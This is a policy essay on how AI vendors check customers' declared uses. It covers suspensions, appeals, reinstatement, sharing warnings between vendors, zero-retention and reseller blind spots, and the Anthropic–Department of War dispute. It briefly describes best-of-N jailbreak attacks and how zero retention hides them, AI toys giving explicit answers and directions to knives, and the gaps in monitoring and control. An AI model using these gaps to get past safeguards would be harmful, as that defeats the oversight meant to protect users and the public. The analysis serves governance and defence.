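When a vendor finds a difference, it must decide whether to suspend the account before asking for an explanation. The trade-off is the same as when it approved applicants, except that harm and cost are now counted per day. If one alarm in five is real, there are four false alarms for every real one. If suspension would cost an honest customer like Tarn $1,000 a day, the vendor should therefore suspend first only when the suspected use would do more than $4,000 of harm a day. Helping children practise their spelling would not reach that level, so the vendor should ask first. Forging visa documents might reach it, and attacking a hospital's network certainly would.

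The customer's answer then determines the response:

| What the vendor learns | Response |
|---|---|
| The new use is permitted and low-risk | Amend the declaration |
| The new use is permitted but needs safeguards or a separate approval | Keep the old use running and block the new one until the customer qualifies |
| The customer gives no answer, or one that the vendor can't confirm | Suspend the doubtful use, then the whole account if the silence continues |
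| The customer's new use is prohibited | End access, and keep the evidence for an appeal |
| A thief or a single end user is responsible | Block the stolen key or that user, and help the customer to fix the weakness |

Tarn might reply that a school had signed up in September. The vendor could let Tarn keep marking adults' essays but block the school's account until Tarn had added protections for children. Microsoft did something similar when it disabled particular subscriptions but kept supplying other services to the Israeli ministry. Another mild option, for a customer in a trusted-access programme, is to restore the ordinary safeguards and leave the rest of the account alone.

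The vendor should give little weight to a safety classifier's block by itself. Anthropic states in its policy that being blocked does not in itself indicate a violation. If the vendor treated every block as evidence of a violation, it would mostly investigate people whose honest work resembles something dangerous.

### Appeals and wrongful suspension

In a useful notice, the vendor tells the customer which activity caused the problem, which part of the approved use it doesn't fit, what evidence would resolve the matter and when the vendor will decide. A notice that says only "You violated our policies" gives an honest customer nothing specific to answer. The vendor may have to leave out how it detected the activity, because a dishonest customer would use that to avoid detection next time, but the vendor can nearly always describe the activity.

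Microsoft disabled the services first, then discussed the decision with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. Acting before hearing the customer is reasonable in an urgent case, as long as someone seriously considers the reply.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, offers a possible model. A platform that suspends a user must give specific reasons and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints rather than leave them entirely to software. The Act was written mainly for services such as social networks and marketplaces, and an AI vendor's contract with a business may offer much less protection. OpenAI's addendum for cybersecurity customers promised neither a warning nor an appeal.

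A business that depends on the model also needs a quick decision. If Tarn can't mark essays for three weeks, its learners will go elsewhere, and winning the appeal won't bring them back. The vendor should have someone other than the original decision-maker review a suspension within a day or two. If the customer was right, the vendor should restore access, refund the customer for the lost time and correct the account's record, so that the next reviewer doesn't count the mistake as a previous offence.

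The vendor should also record how many suspensions it reverses and which kind of alarm caused each one. If customers give a good explanation for nine in ten alarms about daytime use, the vendor should stop treating daytime use as a warning sign.

### Letting a customer back in

After a real violation, the customer may fix the problem and ask to return. Two of the toymakers PIRG criticised in 2025 promised improvements. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes tighter limits on topics and new safeguards that users cannot change, and reports that PIRG found Kumma "better behaved" in a follow-up test. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny, told NBC News it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review".

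PIRG tested both toys again for its 2026 report, after the two companies had made similar promises. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, but the bunny still gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find bleach and knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

A vendor should therefore reapprove a product only if it passes a test run by the vendor or an independent tester. The test should copy the conditions in which the product failed. The bunny's filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked five quick questions might well have passed it. Once the product passes, the vendor could restore access in stages and check a larger sample of conversations for the first few months.

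When a customer's circumstances change, a new declaration is more useful than a test. If Tarn wants to mark the official visa test, it should describe who relies on the marks and who can correct them, just as a new applicant would.

### Warning other vendors

The Israeli unit reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon, and FoloToy apparently moved its bear to Coze. A private warning from the first vendor to the next would have added little in these cases, because newspapers had already published both stories. But most suspensions are never reported in the news, and in those cases a warning could at least help the new vendor ask better questions.

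Banks have legal arrangements for sharing information about suspicious customers. In the United States, section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial institutions registered with FinCEN share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so if they follow the rules. In Britain, members of the fraud-prevention service Cifas record confirmed cases in a shared database. To record a case, a member needs evidence strong enough to take to the police. Another member that finds the record is supposed to make its own enquiries before refusing the customer.

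AI vendors already exchange tips about particular operations, such as the one from OpenAI that led Anthropic to the Kenyan propaganda network. Sharing a standing list of suspended customers would be riskier. If five vendors copied one vendor's mistake, an honest firm could lose access to almost every leading model without knowing why. An agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers could also break competition law.

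A vendor can reduce these risks by sharing only confirmed violations, after the customer has had a chance to appeal. It should describe what happened, such as "this account produced forged employers' references for 40 visa applicants", and let the other vendor decide what to do. It can share urgent technical details immediately, such as a stolen key or the address of a server used in attacks, because it can do so without accusing a named customer. The vendor should also keep a list of everyone it has warned, so that it can send them all a correction if Tarn later proves that a former employee forged the letters.

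## Uses the vendor cannot observe

The vendor needed its records of the account to notice that children had started using Tarn Tutors. Some customers arrange for the vendor to keep no records, and others run the model where the vendor can't see it. In those cases a declaration still helps the vendor sort applicants and binds the customer by contract, but the vendor has little or nothing to check it against.

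The contract also deters lying less when the vendor is unlikely to detect it. If an applicant would gain $50,000 from an undetected lie and the vendor has a 1% chance of finding out, the penalty has to be about $5 million to make lying unprofitable.

When the vendor cannot observe a use, the customer's declaration is still a written promise. An employee, an auditor or a journalist who learns what the customer is really doing can compare it with that promise.

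### What each party can see

| Setting | Vendor | Cloud provider or go-between | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention, bought directly | Each request while its automated systems process it, then mostly account and usage data | Not involved | Its own logs, and the purpose |
| Another company's cloud | Depends on the service: full records, or only what the provider passes on | Often the stored requests and outputs | Its own logs, and the purpose |
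| Unauthorised reseller | Requests, under the name of an account that the real user doesn't own | Every request and answer | The answers, but not which model wrote them |
| Classified government network | No requests or outputs | Depends on the contractor's role | Requests, outputs and what happened next |

Under zero data retention, a safety classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the vendor can't review past requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" attacks, in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Without a record of earlier requests, the vendor can't tell that a new one is part of such an attack.

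Most zero-retention policies let the vendor keep some data. Anthropic may keep a Claude Code session for up to two years if its systems flag a violation, according to its *Zero data retention* guide. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can check them. These exceptions help with openly prohibited requests, but a request that merely doesn't fit the customer's declared use would probably not trigger them.

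Whether Anthropic can see how a cloud customer uses Claude depends on which service the customer chose, a distinction the customer could easily miss. Amazon offers two services. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic handles the data on Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon handles it on Bedrock and any retained data stays in Amazon's environment. Google also offers one version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Anthropic could therefore see a customer's use on one service but not on the other, even if the declaration and the model were the same.

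### Resellers and pooled accounts

An unauthorised reseller buys accounts or creates fake ones, then sells access to them. In 2026, Okta, a company that sells login software, described one called Poison Claude. It advertised Claude at 5–15% of the official price, and said it could charge so little because it pooled accounts with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new customers. Its software sent each customer's requests through one of these accounts. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 872 active users.

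If Anthropic asks what a resold account is for, the reseller answers and may describe a start-up that doesn't exist. The people typing the requests have declared nothing. If the reseller gives each user a separate account, the traffic could also look like an ordinary small developer's, so comparing it with the declared use might reveal nothing odd.

The reseller sees everything that passes through it, so it can leak or sell its users' prompts. It can also quietly substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertised. An honest company could be exposed to these risks because one of its programmers used a reseller to save money.

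Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that misrepresent which product is sending the requests. As with Alibaba's fake accounts, a declaration would do little to enforce this ban. Okta recommends that vendors use passkeys and short-lived credentials for ordinary accounts as well as those in special programmes. Okta sells tools for both, but the advice is sensible. It would not stop someone willing to open accounts one at a time.

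### Keeping records, with exceptions

Anthropic has responded mainly by requiring records for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has kept requests and outputs for at least 30 days for the models listed in its *Covered Models*, which include Fable and Mythos. Its staff can't read these records by default. A small group of approved reviewers can look at content that the automated systems flag, and Anthropic logs each time they do.

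The cybersecurity programme had such a rule earlier. An old version of its application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, stated that organisations with zero data retention were not eligible. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's programme guide still required retention, except that organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos could also use the cyber programme without retention, on every supported model.

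Anthropic offers the Fable exemption to organisations whose privacy duties make retention difficult. When the exemption carries over to the cyber programme, the customer has both weaker blocks and no stored record. Anthropic has then given up much of its ability to check what the customer does, so it is in effect relying on who the customer is.

Amazon Bedrock did not yet support the human review that the programme requires by default, so Anthropic limited the programme there to organisations with the retention exemption. Oddly, this meant that a bank Anthropic had excused from review could use the programme on Bedrock, but a security firm happy to have Anthropic review its work could not.

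Anthropic intends to replace the exemptions with a system that stores the records in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. They will send warnings to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the data. Anthropic has begun introducing the system in phases. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find staff to handle the warnings.

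OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, unless it approves a customer for zero data retention. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after giving written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff don't normally read. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead let staff read the content its classifiers flag.

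OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, the company's answer to customer-held storage. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, and the customer can choose to show OpenAI the underlying content to appeal.

Microsoft has used customers' declarations to decide when monitoring can stop. Under its published process for OpenAI's models on Azure in 2025, Microsoft could store requests and have staff review suspicious ones. A customer with sensitive data could apply for an exemption by describing its use and confirming that it met Microsoft's conditions. If Microsoft agreed, it stopped storing the customer's requests for abuse monitoring and stopped having staff review them.

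It is reasonable for Microsoft to give up its records of use by a hospital that summarises patients' notes, since the risk of misuse is low and the privacy interest is strong. But Microsoft then relies most heavily on a customer's declaration just before it gives up the records that could contradict it. It should therefore check applicants for this arrangement more carefully than ordinary ones, and ask them to confirm their use again at fixed intervals.

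### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most serious test of an unmonitored use restriction involved the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

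Anthropic had already loosened its rules for this customer. Its public policy allows it to tailor restrictions to a government body's mission and legal powers if it thinks the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. The Department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no way to tell whether the Department kept to this policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or the risk scores Claude Gov gave them, and it could not shut down a model after delivery.

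In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that Anthropic was seeking a veto over military operations. The Department of War held that the law and the government should set the limits, and that it could not depend on a supplier that might disagree in the middle of a war.

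A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can only ask, and in this case asking made matters worse. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But in the memo that justified the government's next step, Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

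On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use a different law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

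The formal designation followed on 3 March and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The litigation then went as follows:

- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in California and separately petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because the government had relied on two different laws.
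- **26 March:** The California court blocked the measures before it for the time being.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case.
- **27 August:** The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
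- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include openly enforcing a contract.

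Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse thought the full court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

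### Who decides and who can check

The dispute was mostly about who may decide which uses are allowed. A win for either side would have left open the question of who can verify that the customer keeps to those uses.

If the Department had accepted both bans, Anthropic would have had no way to detect a breach itself and would have depended on the Department's own staff or a leak to learn of one. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Department's lawyers and inspectors, Congress and the courts would have had to check that the uses were lawful.

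The Department has a fair argument that elected governments should make military decisions and that a commander needs to know what a tool will do. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses. But a vendor knows its model's weaknesses, and refusing to sell the model for a task it might fail at is different from vetoing an operation. The Department could have bought from another vendor, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

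The Department also had a verification problem. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might change how Claude behaved during a conflict. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model after delivery, and noted that the Department and its cloud providers tested each new version first. The D.C. Circuit majority was less reassured, because the Department would need new versions and Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains them. Tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. So the Department relied partly on Anthropic's statement about the model, and Anthropic relied partly on the Department's statement about its use, though neither could fully check what the other said.

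A vendor may not know whether its model played a role in a particular military strike. Newsweek reported that a strike during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The American military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

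His ignorance is consistent with what the court found about Anthropic's access, but it is not evidence of whether Claude was involved. Even if Anthropic had been able to read every prompt, it might have learned whether Claude had suggested the target, but not whether the officer who approved the strike had studied the evidence for an hour or clicked a button after five seconds. A ban on autonomous warfare depends on that difference, so the vendor would need records of what people did as well as what the model wrote.

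### Substitutes for direct monitoring

Every substitute moves the vendor's trust to somebody else.

| Substitute | What it can reveal | Trust it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Whether a sample of records fits the declaration | That the auditor is competent and independent, and that the customer produces all its records |
| Customer-held logs, with warnings to the customer | Stolen credentials and misuse by individual staff | That the customer acts on warnings about itself |
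| Customer-held logs, with a limited signal to the vendor | The type and severity of suspected misuse | That the automated system is accurate, and that the customer explains honestly |
| Review by cleared staff | What people do with the model on a classified network | That the customer lets the reviewers see the relevant work, and that they can report a breach |

Suppose a bank employee uses the bank's approved cyber access to attack a former landlord. If a warning goes to the bank's security team, they can stop him, and they know more about his job than any vendor does. But if the bank's managers ordered an attack on a competitor, the warning would go to an organisation with reason to ignore it. Anthropic's planned system is therefore much better against thieves and rogue staff than against a customer that lied on its form.

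OpenAI's design protects better against a dishonest customer, because OpenAI also receives a signal and can cut off access. But a signal that contains only the label "cyber misuse, high severity" is hard to judge, because an approved testing firm could trigger it while doing exactly what it declared. OpenAI would have to ask the firm for an explanation, and a dishonest firm could show it only the innocent parts of the record.

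Both companies could make these systems more useful by giving the automated reviewer the customer's declaration. The reviewer could then report that an account had started testing networks outside its approved list, without revealing which ones. This would require the declaration to have fields that software can check, such as permitted targets or types of data. Neither company's announcement mentions comparing a customer's use with its declaration.

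Unlike software, an outside auditor can visit the customer and question its staff. The auditor can also see confidential material that the customer would never give to the vendor. However, the customer may be paying the auditor, and the customer can move work it wants to hide to an account that the auditor doesn't know about. As a precaution, the customer can send the vendor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone changes the log. The auditor can then detect later edits, but not requests that were never logged.

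A vendor's reviewers need security clearances to work on a classified network. A vendor can become eligible for such work, as Anthropic did when it received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But cleared employees aren't entitled to see every operation, and they may be unable to tell their own managers what they find. The customer might also regard them as the vendor's spies, given how the Department reacted to a single question.

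Government inspectors would probably be more acceptable to the Department. The contract could let an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, examine the logs and tell Anthropic only whether the Department had kept to the two bans. Anthropic would have to trust that the inspector was independent of the officials under review, which is a lot to ask, but less than trusting the unit that uses the model to report its own breaches.

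A vendor should choose a substitute for observation before it approves the use, because it has little bargaining power once the customer depends on the model. If the customer rejects every substitute, the vendor should ask whether it would still supply the model if the declaration turned out to be false. It may well decide to supply a model for a hospital's note-summarising tool, since most of the harmful things the customer could do with it instead are possible without it, but it should usually refuse to supply a model that can attack well-defended networks.
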